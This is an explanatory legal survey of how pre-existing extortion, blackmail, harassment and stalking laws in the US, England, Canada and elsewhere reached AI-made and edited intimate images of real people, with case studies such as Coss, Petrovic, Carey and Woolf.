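# How far existing extortion, harassment and publicity law reached synthetic intimate imagery

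## Synthetic intimate images and the years before dedicated laws

A synthetic intimate image is a realistic nude or sexual photograph or video of an identifiable real person, made or altered with software without that person's consent. The term excludes images of invented people. People now make most of these images with artificial intelligence (AI), but they made cruder ones by hand in photo and video editors long before. Journalists and legislators often use the wider word "deepfake", which joins "deep learning" (the branch of AI behind the technique) to "fake" and covers any realistic AI-made picture, video or audio, sexual or not.

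Synthetic intimate images made with AI began to spread online in late 2017, when hardly any country had a law that mentioned them. Until countries passed such laws, victims and prosecutors turned to older laws on blackmail, stalking, real intimate photographs, child abuse material, obscenity, publicity rights, defamation and data protection. Whether an older law helped depended on what someone had done with the image and what that law required a court to find.

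### How people make them

Face swapping puts one person's face over another's in an existing sexual photograph or video. The software first processes pictures of the target, often hundreds or thousands of them, until it can redraw that face at the angles and with the expressions the footage requires. It then lays the redrawn face over the performer's, frame by frame. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, a survey of American criminal statutes, explains one common design, the generative adversarial network, as a game between two programs. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or fake. Each time the discriminator detects a fake, training adjusts the generator, until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the fakes from real pictures.

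A nudify tool needs only one ordinary photograph of a clothed person, from which it makes a picture with the same face and an invented naked body. Much of this imagery now comes from diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a picture of something that never happened.

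A face-swapped video shows another person's real naked body, while a nudified photograph shows one generated by software. Because neither exposes the target's own body, a law that assumes a camera once recorded the victim undressed is poorly suited to both.

### From film stars to classmates

Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the Reddit forum for deepfake pornography to 2 November 2017. The videos drew wide attention on 11 December, when the journalist Samantha Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, described one that put the actress Gal Gadot's face on a pornographic performer. Film stars were convenient targets because the software needed many sharp pictures of one face. Williams (2023), in *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*, reports that forum members soon traded tips for working from fewer pictures,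 so that they could use those of friends, former classmates and coworkers. After Reddit banned the forum in 2018, its members and imitators moved elsewhere. In 2019 the research firm Deeptrace counted around 15,000 deepfake videos online, roughly twice the previous year's number. About 96 percent were pornographic, and every pornographic one it examined showed women.

That same year, an app called DeepNude let users create fake nudes of women from photographs. It could not do the same to men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. Its successors require no skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies involved, reports that any user can upload a yearbook photo or a social media post and get an "undressed" version within minutes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that investigators have found more than 100 such apps in the Apple and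 Google stores. Other sellers use websites or bots on the messaging service Telegram that take paid credits. General-purpose tools have also been used. According to Mohlin, the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that flooded the social network X in January 2024 probably came from a free Microsoft image generator. Later, users had Grok, the chatbot built into X, produce thousands of images of women and girls in the site's comment threads.

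The targets changed along with the tools. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 items of synthetic sexual imagery from the anonymous forum 4chan and found that 55.8 percent of the targets were not celebrities, against 4.7 percent in earlier studies. Some of that gap probably reflects the choice of sources, since the earlier work covered dedicated nudify platforms and libraries of downloadable models, whereas 4chan users can ask strangers to make a picture of someone they know. Still, the direction agrees with Williams's account of the Reddit years and with early arrests in South Korea, where police caught 248 people, 110 of them under 18, in the first seventeen months or so of a new offence (Lee, *Deepfake and Acquaintance Abuse Punishments Surge... Half Are Teenagers*).

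This greatly changed the cases to which the older laws might apply. In 2017 the typical target had a commercially valuable face and could afford lawyers, and the typical maker was an anonymous hobbyist. By 2026 the target might be a schoolgirl and the maker a boy in her class who had paid a company for the image. The boy is easier to find than the hobbyist was, and the company is a new possible defendant.

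### Six acts that a law might address

A single incident can involve several people who each do something different, and laws rarely cover all of it.

- Making the image, or asking someone else to make it. England and Wales now treat these as two separate offences.
- Keeping it, which includes saving or watching a file that somebody else made. South Korean lawmakers voted in 2024 to punish this too, as CBS News reported.
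- Threatening to share it. A threat can work on a victim when no image exists at all, and the English offence covers that situation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act* (2024), a circular to police.
- Sharing it, whether with one friend or with the whole internet. The two may differ in law. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress on the federal statute of that name, points out that the Act forbids people to "publish" such images without defining the word, so a court might decide that a message to one person does not count.
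- Supplying the tool. Taiwan's code, in the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Code of the Republic of China* (2023), punishes people who provide tools for profit so that others can record real sexual images without consent. Its article on synthetic images has no matching clause.
- Hosting the result. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites from many kinds of claim over material that their users post, though not from federal criminal charges.

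Williams uses a hypothetical to show why the distinction between making and sharing matters. A neighbour or coworker makes several fake sexual videos of a woman for his own entertainment, and she finds out. California's 2019 statute gives her no remedy unless he shares them. Older laws have the same problem, since legislators wrote most of them with one particular act in mind.

### Elements, and how courts read them

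A criminal offence consists of facts called elements, and the prosecutor must prove every one beyond reasonable doubt. If any element is not proved, the court must acquit, however badly the accused behaved.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the English offence of making an image requires the prosecutor to prove that the accused intentionally created what appears to be a photograph or film of another person, who looks adult and is in an intimate state. The prosecutor must also prove that this person did not consent and that the accused did not reasonably believe that they had. There is no need to prove motive, sharing or harm. The accused has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse.

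Virginia's offence, in the Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*, requires that the accused disseminated or sold the image maliciously and with the intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. Since February 2026, a man in England who makes a fake nude of a colleague commits an offence even if he only keeps it on his phone, but he would not commit this offence in Virginia because he has not disseminated or sold the image. If he then posts it to a forum of strangers, a Virginian prosecutor can show dissemination but must still prove the intent, and Williams thinks a defendant could plausibly answer that he acted out of "admiration". Williams describes the evidence that most people share these images for sexual gratification, without wanting the target to know, as anecdotal, but if it is right, any law that requires an intention to distress the victim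 will miss a good part of the conduct.

An offence may also have an element that concerns the image itself, such as a requirement that a private photograph show the victim's body, which a fake does not meet. A court must then decide whether to treat the fake like a real photograph anyway, since the injury to the victim may be much the same.

Criminal courts mostly refuse to reason that way, because the principle of fair notice requires that people be able to know from the text of the law, before they act, what is a crime. In 1931, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had moved a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered stolen automobiles, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle" that did not run on rails. Those words could describe an aeroplane, but the Court reasoned that they would make an ordinary reader think of something that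 travels on land. American courts also apply the rule of lenity, under which a real ambiguity about the breadth of a criminal statute counts in the defendant's favour. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly bars courts from extending an offence by analogy to the disadvantage of the accused.

A statute can still apply to technology that did not exist when it was passed. A law against demanding money with threats, for example, covers a threat sent by email. Problems arise when a statute uses specific words, such as "photograph" or "private", or a definition that assumes a real event. Much of the variation among existing bodies of law depends on whether they use general or specific words.

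Civil courts, where one party sues another for money or an order, have more room to act than criminal courts. The claimant usually has to show only that the facts are more likely than not, and the defendant does not face prison. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges also created many of the claims themselves and can adapt them, though they are not always willing to. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected the claim of a young woman whose portrait a flour company had used in its advertisements, on the ground that there was no general legal right to privacy. The state legislature responded with a statute the next year. In 1905 Georgia's supreme court recognised the right without a statute, in a similar case brought by a man whose picture an insurer had used.

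Courts have less of this freedom when the civil claim rests on a statute, because they must go back to the text. In 2022 Congress created a federal right to sue over the disclosure of intimate images, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether that right extends to altered images. Civil claims also place a greater burden on victims. Mohlin stresses that lawsuits are slow, expensive and often retraumatizing, and that a defendant may have no money to pay, whereas in a criminal case the police and the prosecutor do the work.

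### When the dedicated statutes arrived

A dedicated statute is one whose text expressly covers fake or altered intimate images. Dating these laws takes care because a law can pass, be signed and take effect on different days. Taiwan's legislature approved its amendments on 7 January 2023, as Taipei Times (2023) reported the next morning, but they were not promulgated until February. Canada's reform became law a month before its main provisions took effect. The dates for the earliest statutes come from the law firm Williams Mullen's *Virginia Takes First Step to Address "Deep Fake" Images and Video* (2019), Mirell and Geller's *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes* (2019) on California, and Oh's *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment* on South Korea. The dates for the latest come from government sources, the Ministry of Justice's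 *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* and Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026).

| Place | Date | Acts covered | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | In force 1 July 2019 | Sharing (crime) | Williams Mullen |
| California | In force 1 January 2020 | Sharing (right to sue only) | Mirell and Geller |
| South Korea | In force 25 June 2020 | Making and sharing | Oh |
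| Taiwan | Promulgated 8 February 2023 | Making in order to share, and sharing | Taiwan's Ministry of Justice |
| England and Wales | In force 31 January 2024 | Sharing and threatening to share | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States (federal) | In force 19 May 2025; removal duties for platforms from 19 May 2026 | Publishing and threatening to publish; hosting | Congressional Research Service |
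| England and Wales | In force 6 February 2026 | Making and requesting | Ministry of Justice |
| Canada | In force 18 July 2026 | Sharing and threatening to share | Justice Canada |

The table leaves out most American states and most of continental Europe. Mohlin's list of American states with criminal statutes, which is not exhaustive, includes 22. An EU directive of 2024 obliges member states to criminalise some of this conduct, but Fedorczyk, in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, found that many national codes did not yet do so. Victims in those countries still have only existing law to rely on.

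The evidence on how far existing law reached therefore comes from cases about acts committed before each country's date in the table. The date of the act matters because a new crime cannot apply to what people did before it existed, so a trial in 2025 over an image from 2023 may still depend on the older law. The date also varies by type of act. In England, someone who shared a synthetic intimate image in March 2024 fell under the dedicated statute, while someone who made one that month without sharing it remained under existing law.

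Court records give an incomplete picture of where existing law failed to reach synthetic intimate images. When police or prosecutors decide that no offence fits, they usually bring no charge, so there is no judgment. Statements about what an older law covered are a poor substitute because they can conflict. Williams, writing in 2023, placed Canada among the countries that already treated synthetic intimate images as nonconsensual pornography. In 2026, Justice Canada explained the reform by saying that the existing offence did not apply to them.

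## Extortion and blackmail: threats to publish a fake image

Canada's older intimate-image offence required a real photograph, but its extortion offence does not mention images. Neither do the general extortion laws of the United States and England. These laws all punish a person who backs a demand with a threat, whether the threat is to post a nude picture or to tell a husband about an affair. Police and journalists call the crime sextortion when the threat concerns sexual images.

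### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main US federal offence is section 875(d) of Title 18 of the US Code. A prosecutor must show that the accused sent a message across a state or national border, that it contained a threat to damage someone's property or reputation or to accuse them of a crime, and that the accused intended to extort "money or other thing of value". The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

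Those words leave open which threats count, since plenty of lawful bargaining involves a threat to somebody's reputation. The question arose in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Coss* (2012), an appeal by two people who had tried to sell the actor John Stamos photographs from a party five years earlier. They wrote to him first as a seventeen-year-old he had supposedly made pregnant and later as a man called Brian, and threatened to release the pictures unless he paid. They settled on a price of $680,000.

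Selling photographs to a tabloid is usually lawful, and the defendants argued that the statute should cover only threats to do something unlawful in itself. The court held instead that the threat must be "wrongful", and that a threat to reputation is wrongful if the person making it has no right to the thing demanded apart from the threat. A country club manager may threaten to publish a list of members who have not paid their dues, because the members will still owe the money after he publishes it, but someone who demands money to keep quiet about an affair has no basis for the demand once the affair is public.

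This point matters more for fakes than it did for Stamos. Before the dedicated statutes, posting a fake nude of an adult often broke no criminal law, so on the defendants' reading a blackmailer could have argued that he had only threatened to do something legal. The defendants accepted that a civil wrong would be enough, and defamation might have been one, but the prosecutor would then have had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt as well. The court also observed that extortion law fills a gap by punishing threats to reveal true information that people are usually free to reveal. A threat to publish something false is an easier case. The First Amendment did not protect the defendants because it does not cover extortionate threats. The court upheld sentences of 48 months for conspiracy and 24 months on each extortion count, to run at the same time.

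In English law, a person commits blackmail under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to back it up. The maximum sentence is fourteen years in prison.

The Act does not define menaces, so the meaning comes from cases. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026), a law journal article, explains that a menace can be a threat of anything harmful or unpleasant to the victim, judged by its effect on a person of ordinary firmness. The threatened act may be lawful, and the threatened allegation may be true or false. The American wording in section 875(d) is narrower in one respect, because it requires a threat to property or reputation. An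 American defendant who had promised to label the picture as AI-made could argue that it would have humiliated the victim without damaging her reputation, but that argument would be of little help to an English defendant.

Canada's offence is the broadest. Section 346 of the *Criminal Code* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) applies to anyone who, without reasonable justification or excuse and "with intent to obtain anything", uses threats, accusations, menaces or violence to induce or try to induce a person to do anything. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. *Extortion Lawyers*, a guide by the law firm Pender Litigation, accordingly treats threats over real and fabricated images alike.

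In all three countries the offence is complete before the victim pays. Canada's section expressly covers attempts to induce, and English blackmail consists of making the demand. The Eleventh Circuit, another American appeals court, publishes model jury instructions for the related offence of extortion by threats of violence, under which the government need not prove that the defendant meant to carry out the threat or obtained anything by it. So the blackmailer need not have a picture. The Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, describes criminals who send mass emails claiming to hold compromising material that they do not have.

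### Four versions of one case

Suppose a man runs a colleague's holiday photograph through a nudify tool and threatens to send the result to everyone at work. He might make the same threat with the same picture to get $3,000, real nude photographs of her, or sex, or he might demand nothing.

| What he demands | United States, § 875(d) | England, blackmail | Canada, extortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
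| $3,000 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Real nude photographs | Probably covered | Not normally | Covered |
| Sex | Covered, on one appeals court's reading | Not normally | Covered |
| Nothing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The American results in the middle rows depend on the words "thing of value". In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Petrovic* (2012), a man had secretly filmed his wife having sex with him. When she said she was leaving, he threatened to put the videos and her private messages online unless she stayed. He argued on appeal that nobody can assign a value to a sexual relationship. The court replied that value is subjective and depends on how much the defendant values the thing he wants. It cited rulings in which judges had counted sexual favours, a prisoner's visits from a spouse, and the time and attention of a younger woman. American judges have since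 counted an apology too. If those things qualify, real nude photographs should as well.

The ruling binds only the federal courts of seven states. Petrovic had also conceded that intangible things can be things of value, so nobody argued otherwise. In 1959 a different appeals court read the same phrase in a theft statute to exclude intangibles, though it relied on that statute's particular history.

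English law fails on both because section 34 of the Theft Act confines "gain" and "loss" to money or other property. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) concludes that a demand for sexual images with no money involved will not normally be blackmail, although it may well be another offence. A prosecutor might argue that the images are property. A printed photograph would be, but a digital file is doubtful. An English court held in the late 1970s that information was not property, so a student who read an examination paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. The prosecution's case is stronger if the man meant to sell the pictures, because he would then be acting with a view to gaining money.

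In England, a man who threatens to publish a fake image unless the victim gives him £50 faces up to fourteen years in prison for blackmail, but the same threat made to obtain sex is not blackmail. If the victim gives in, a prosecutor can consider sexual offences on the ground that she did not agree freely. If she refuses, the prosecutor has far fewer offences to choose from. Limiting blackmail to demands for money or other property makes sense in a statute about theft, where the drafters put it in 1968, but it makes little sense for sextortion.

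Canada has no such limit. Its Supreme Court decided in *R. v. Davis* in 1999 that "anything" includes sexual favours. The demand can be even smaller. Law360 Canada's *Newfoundland decision proves extortion can involve more than money* describes a case in which a man told a hospital administrative assistant that more patient information would come out unless someone senior contacted him within 24 hours.

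None of these laws covers the last version, because a threat made only to frighten or humiliate seeks nothing in return. Stalking and harassment laws may apply, but mostly to repeated acts. Often, though, the threat carries an implied demand. The jury convicted Petrovic even though he had told his wife that he was not blackmailing her, that he kept the material for his own "protection", and that she should "be smart".

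### Threat offences that depend on the image

Legislators have tried to cover threats made without a demand, but England's first attempt used a definition that excluded fakes. In 2021 Parliament made it a crime to threaten to disclose a private sexual photograph or film with intent to cause distress. The UK government explained that existing offences, including blackmail, already covered many such threats, and that it had kept the new offence as close as possible to the 2015 "revenge porn" offence while the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, finished a review.

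Section 35 of the 2015 Act excluded an altered or combined picture if it was "only private or sexual by virtue of the alteration or combination". This ruled out nudified photographs. It also ruled out face swaps, because the victim appeared in the sexual scene only as a result of the editing. In March 2021 the Law Commission said that the law did not cover sharing a picture with someone's head added to a pornographic image, and that it dealt inadequately with threats (New Law Journal, 2021).

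Under the new offence, the prosecution did not have to prove that the image existed. A man who had only a fake but told the victim that it was a real photograph could therefore probably be guilty, since he was threatening to disclose a private sexual photograph. If he admitted that he had made it with an app, he was threatening to disclose something that the definition excluded, even though this threat could frighten the victim just as much, because her employer and family would not know whether the image was real.

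When the threat came with a demand for money, it did not matter whether a fake met a legal definition of an image, because the offence of blackmail does not contain one. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a summary of its final report, lists blackmail among the offences that prosecutors sometimes use "where specific facts permit". The Commission's earlier *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims* had proposed to cover both faked images and sextortion, whether the demand was for money, more images or both. In 2024 a dedicated English offence replaced the older intimate image offences. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Communications Offences* places it in section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A man who threatens to post a fake unless he is sent real intimate images now commits that offence, which carries a far lower maximum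 sentence than blackmail.

### Charges and sentences

In August 2023 a Dutch court sentenced a 26-year-old man to four years in prison, one of them suspended, according to DutchNews' *Man jailed for blackmailing girls with fake nude photos* (2023). Under a false name, he chatted on Snapchat with girls aged 12 to 16. He made fake nudes from their Instagram pictures and threatened to post them unless the girls sent real ones. One 15-year-old sent him 30 photographs and videos. In several cases he also sent pictures to the victims' friends, and the pictures spread around the girls' schools. Twenty-one girls complained to the police, who think the true number of victims is far higher. The court ordered him to pay his victims compensation of between €1,000 and nearly €8,000.

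This was the second version of the hypothetical case, which the English offence of blackmail would not normally cover. It is a weaker test than it looks because the victims were children, and the real pictures he obtained were child abuse material. A prosecutor in almost any country could have built a case on those pictures alone.

With adult victims, American prosecutors have tended to choose other charges even when the facts looked like extortion. Joshua Stilman, of Commerce Township, Michigan, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In early 2025 he made AI nudes of a woman from her public pictures and threatened to release them to her nearly 100,000 followers if she stopped answering his messages. Her replies could arguably have counted as a thing of value, given the ruling on time and attention that the Eighth Circuit cited. But cyberstalking carries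 up to five years in prison and section 875(d) only two, and a prosecutor who charges cyberstalking need not prove that the defendant sought a thing of value. The judge set sentencing for 21 May 2026.

The U.S. Department of Justice said that James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, sent harassing messages to at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, including real and AI-generated nude images of them. *Feds Convict First Person for Crimes Under ‘Take It Down’ Act*, published by Daily Citizen, the news site of the campaign group Focus on the Family, quotes prosecutors as saying that he also demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate images he had made of their daughters. Section 875(d) would have suited that threat, because it covers threats to the reputation of "the addressee or of another". The Department instead announced convictions for cyberstalking,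 creating obscene material and publishing digital forgeries, the last under the new Take It Down Act. Strahler was sentenced to 15 years, according to Cole's (2026) *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

The two-year maximum for each extortion count is probably a large part of the explanation. Petrovic received 96 months for two extortion counts and four stalking counts. Consecutive sentences on the extortion counts alone could have totaled no more than 48 months.

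Prosecutors sometimes charge extortion alongside graver offences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jackson Man Sentenced to Over 27 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) records that a 24-year-old from Jackson, Mississippi, received 27.5 years in July 2026 for a scheme that included extortion, cyberstalking and attempted production of child pornography. In Britain, Beau-Jack Mensforth, aged 20, pleaded guilty to 17 charges including blackmail and received 14.5 years. Otto (2026), in *British man sentenced to more than 14 years in Com network sextortion*, describes him as a recruiter for an online group that targeted young girls. Neither account mentions fakes, so these cases show how heavily courts punish sextortion in general, but not whether an image must be real. An Israeli case may help answer that question. Prosecutors there have charged a 44-year-old Tel Aviv man with blackmailing women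 with AI-generated sexual images, according to The Jerusalem Post's *State indicts Tel Aviv man for using AI-generated sexual images for blackmail*, but these are only accusations.

### Offenders in other countries

Every extortion law covers demands for money. The scammers who make them may never have met the victim and may live on another continent. In 2025 a 16-year-old in Kentucky, Elijah Heacock, killed himself after someone made AI nudes of him and demanded $3,000. Roenker, who describes the case in a magazine of the New Jersey State Bar Foundation, adds that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 500,000 reports of sextortion scams against minors in 2024. That figure does not separate fake images from real ones. The FBI estimates that at least 20 teenagers have killed themselves because of such scams since 2021.

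These offenders seldom escape because a court lacks jurisdiction, meaning the legal power to try the case. Section 875(d) covers messages in foreign commerce. English law was less clear until the Court of Appeal decided *R. v Pogmore* (2017). A balloon pilot who had lost his contract emailed two company directors in England with demands and threats to publicise a website about his grievances. The trial judge stopped the case because the pilot was in Nepal when he sent the emails.

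The difficulty came from a 1971 House of Lords ruling that a man who posted a blackmail letter in the Isle of Wight to someone in West Germany made his demand when he posted it, so an English court could try him. Pogmore's lawyers argued that if a demand is made where the sender is, he had made his in Nepal. The Court of Appeal accepted that judges must read criminal statutes strictly, but it relied on a 1993 Act on cross-border dishonesty, which treats a demand sent from abroad to a place in England as communicated there. It ordered a new trial.

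Even where a court has the power to try an extortionist, the police must first find out who he is. The account will usually have a false name, and the records that might reveal the real one may belong to a company in another country, which may release them only after a formal request between governments. By then the company may have deleted them. The same obstacles arise in cases without extortion. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* describes the case of Cara Hunter, a Northern Irish politician whose face someone put into a pornographic video during an election campaign, apparently to intimidate her. Three years later the police had still not identified the maker, which the article attributes to anonymity, data held across borders and the difficulty of tracing synthetic media.

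Even when the police can name a suspect abroad, they need the other country to arrest and extradite him. This takes both countries a good deal of work, which a single demand for a few thousand dollars may not seem to justify. A scammer with hundreds of victims in a dozen countries can look like a minor offender to each police force.

Older extortion law has an advantage in extradition, because countries usually extradite people only for conduct that both treat as a crime. Demanding money with threats is a crime nearly everywhere, whereas many countries still have no offence that covers a synthetic intimate image. Neighbouring countries can cooperate well. FOX 7 Austin's *Canadian man gets 33 years for online sextortion targeting American children* (2026) reports that Texas investigators' leads brought about the arrest of Ramanan Pathmanathan of Toronto, who had targeted children across the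 United States for a year. He pleaded guilty in a federal court to producing child pornography and to coercing and enticing a minor, and extortion was not among the charges he admitted.

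## Harassment, stalking and malicious communications

Extortion law does not help a woman whose colleague posts a fake nude of her without demanding anything. Harassment and stalking laws are the natural next resort because they punish how an offender treats a person, largely regardless of whether he uses letters, phone calls or pictures. None of them requires a real photograph. But legislators mostly wrote them with offenders who pursue their victims in mind, and a man who makes a fake to amuse his friends may try to keep her from finding out.

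### What the offences require

The US federal offence, known as cyberstalking, is section 2261A of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. The accused must have used the mail, the internet or another means of interstate communication for a "course of conduct", which federal law defines as two or more acts with a continuity of purpose. The accused must also have intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them with one of those aims. The conduct must either put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury or involve "substantial emotional distress". The wording on distress favours prosecutors, because it is enough that the conduct would reasonably be expected to cause distress, and distress to the victim's close family or partner also counts.

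The maximum sentence rises by five years if the victim is under 18. This increase ordinarily does not apply if the offender is also under 18, or is no more than three years older than a victim aged 15 to 17, so most pupils who nudify a classmate would not face it.

In England the main statute is the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*. Parliament passed it after several well-known stalking cases, but *Protection from harassment or stalking* (Oxford University Press, 2016), a textbook chapter, notes that its wide wording covers much else. A person must not pursue a course of conduct that amounts to harassment of another, which includes causing alarm or distress, if he knows or ought to know that it does. He ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think so, and meaning no harm is not in itself a defence. In 2012 Parliament added stalking offences and listed examples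 of stalking behaviour, including publishing material "relating or purporting to relate to a person". The drafters were probably thinking of false profiles and malicious web pages, but the phrase also closely fits a fake nude with a woman's name attached.

England also has two offences that can be committed with a single message. Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it an offence to send a grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing message over a public network. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that the offence is complete when the message is sent, even if nobody receives it. The sender must have intended the message to be offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing, or known that reasonable people might see it that way. The offence under section 1 of the Malicious Communications Act 1988 is harder to prove, because one of the sender's purposes must be to cause distress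 or anxiety to the recipient or to someone else the sender expects the message to reach. The message must also be sent to another person, and posting it on a website may not count.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015* (2015) addresses online abuse in general. Under section 22, the accused must have posted something intending to cause harm, defined as serious emotional distress. The post must have caused the victim such distress, and must have been likely to cause it to an ordinary reasonable person in the same position. The Act covers information about the victim "whether truthful or untruthful", so it covers fakes.

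| Offence | Acts needed | State of mind | Effect on the victim | Usual maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US cyberstalking | Two or more | Intent to harass, intimidate, injure or kill | Fear, or distress that was at least to be expected | 5 years |
| English harassment | Two or more | Knew or ought to have known | Normally alarm or distress | 6 months |
| English stalking, serious form | Two or more | Knew or ought to have known | Fear of violence, or serious distress that disrupts daily life | 10 years |
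| English section 127 | One | Intended or knew how people might see the message | None | 6 months |
| English malicious communications | One | Purpose of causing distress or anxiety | None | 2 years |
| New Zealand section 22 | One | Intent to cause serious distress | Serious distress | 2 years |

### Patrick Carey

Between about August 2019 and September 2021, Patrick Carey of Seaford, on Long Island, posted sexual images of young women to a pornographic website. He had taken pictures from their social media accounts, many dating from middle school or high school, and put their faces on the bodies of women having sex. According to Long Island Business' *Seaford Man Sentenced to Jail and 10 Years' Probation as Sex Offender*, he also published the women's full names, addresses and telephone numbers, and encouraged other users to send them lurid images and sexual threats.

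The victims did much of the investigating. They had all gone to the same high school, and some had received social media notifications that Carey had taken screenshots of pictures that later appeared, altered, on the site. About eleven of them went to the police in 2021. Detectives arrested him on 5 September, a few hours after his last post.

On 12 December 2022 Carey pleaded guilty to promoting a sexual performance by a child, stalking in the second degree, aggravated harassment in the second degree as a hate crime, and endangering the welfare of a child. In April 2023 Judge Robert Bogle sentenced him to six months in jail and ten years' probation with sex offender conditions. Carey must also register as a sex offender, and the judge ordered him to stay away from 14 victims for eight years.

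Nassau County District Attorney Anne Donnelly thought Carey almost got away with it. She told the LI Herald, for *Donnelly proposes new legislation following Seaford man's sentencing for 'deepfake' porn*, that making a fake image, even a sexually explicit one, was not a crime in New York. NBC New York's *Battling 'Deepfakes'* reports her as saying that Carey was going to jail only because of a single image of an underage girl, and concludes that his other fakes broke no law.

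That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the plea. Two of the felonies Carey admitted do not depend on anyone's age. One form of New York's second-degree stalking offence fits the facts closely. It covers a person who stalks ten or more people in ten or more separate transactions, intending to harass, annoy or alarm each one, by conduct likely to make them reasonably fear physical injury or a sex offence. Second-degree aggravated harassment mainly covers threats and harassing calls, but it becomes a more serious offence when the offender chooses victims because of a characteristic such as their sex. Each of these felonies carried up to four years in prison, so the judge could have jailed Carey without the child count.

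Still, the fakes alone would probably not have supported either felony. A fake nude humiliates the woman in it but does not usually make her fear an attack, while publishing her home address beside it with an invitation to threaten her does. If Carey had posted the same pictures for two years without names, addresses or encouragement to other users, the stalking and harassment counts would have lost most of their support. Donnelly was therefore right on the narrower point that New York did not punish people for making or posting a fake of an adult. She also had a reason to stress that gap, since she was proposing a bill to close it.

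The underage image led to the most serious of the four counts, promoting a sexual performance by a child, which carries a maximum of seven years. That count explains the sex offender registration and the unusually long probation, neither of which normally follows a stalking conviction in New York. Accounts of the image differ. NBC New York describes it as a picture that Carey used in one of his fakes, while the LI Herald calls it a sexually explicit image of an underage girl. Long Island Business mentions a woman who found an explicit picture of herself, taken when she was underage, on the same site. If the image was a real photograph, the child count is not evidence of how New York law treated fakes.

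Delfino had imagined a similar case before Carey's arrest. In *Pornographic Deepfakes* (2019), an article in the Fordham Law Review, a jilted man called Othello puts his former girlfriend's face into a pornographic video and posts it on several sites with her contact details. The police tell her that he has broken no law. Carey's plea suggests that they gave up too soon. Othello acted in revenge, posted the video more than once, and made it likely that strangers would approach her by including her contact details. A federal prosecutor could also have cited *United States v. Sayer* (2014), in which an appeals court upheld the cyberstalking conviction of a man who had posted sex videos of his former girlfriend and false advertisements that brought strangers to her home. The court rejected his First Amendment defense because the amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a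 crime.

### Offenders who contacted their victims

The recent federal cases are easier than Othello's, because the offenders sent messages to the victims themselves. Joshua Stilman threatened to release AI nudes if a woman stopped answering him, and James Strahler sent real and fake nudes to at least six women. Both left a written record of repeated contact, which was strong evidence of the course of conduct, the intent and the distress.

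Strahler's 15-year sentence gives an exaggerated picture of what cyberstalking law can do, because he had also admitted other crimes. According to Cole, Strahler's devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI.

Contact and distribution are easier to tell apart in a South Korean case involving a Telegram chat room that circulated fakes of a student at Inha University. A man named Yoo downloaded some of the fakes and sent them to her acquaintances eight times in November and December 2023. He also called or texted her ten times in about a month. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake' Synthetic Photo Distribution and Stalking, 1-Year Prison Sentence in Second Trial*, she told him to stop contacting her, and he boasted in the chat room about reaching her. He claimed he had only wanted to warn her that the room existed. The trial court did not believe him, and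 the Seoul High Court upheld his one-year prison sentence in November 2024.

South Korea had had a dedicated statute since 2020, and prosecutors used it for the eight occasions on which the offender sent the imagery. The stalking charge covered the calls and texts. The case therefore shows that stalking law is a useful addition when an offender approaches the victim, but it does not settle whether a Korean court would have treated the distribution alone as stalking.

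### Posts that nobody sent to the victims

Alex Woolf, a former BBC Young Composer of the Year, downloaded ordinary clothed pictures of 15 women he knew, posted them on Reddit and asked other users to paste the faces onto pornographic performers. He then put the results on adult sites. He did not need to contact the women to do any of this. One woman found out in January 2021 from an anonymous email, and a second email in March named Woolf. She recognised another victim, who helped her trace the rest.

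In August 2021 Alex Woolf admitted 15 charges under section 127, as the BBC reported in *Composer Alex Woolf posted stolen pictures on porn sites*. The court gave him 20 weeks in prison, suspended for two years, with 180 hours of unpaid work and a sex offender programme. He had to pay each woman £100 and may not contact any of them again.

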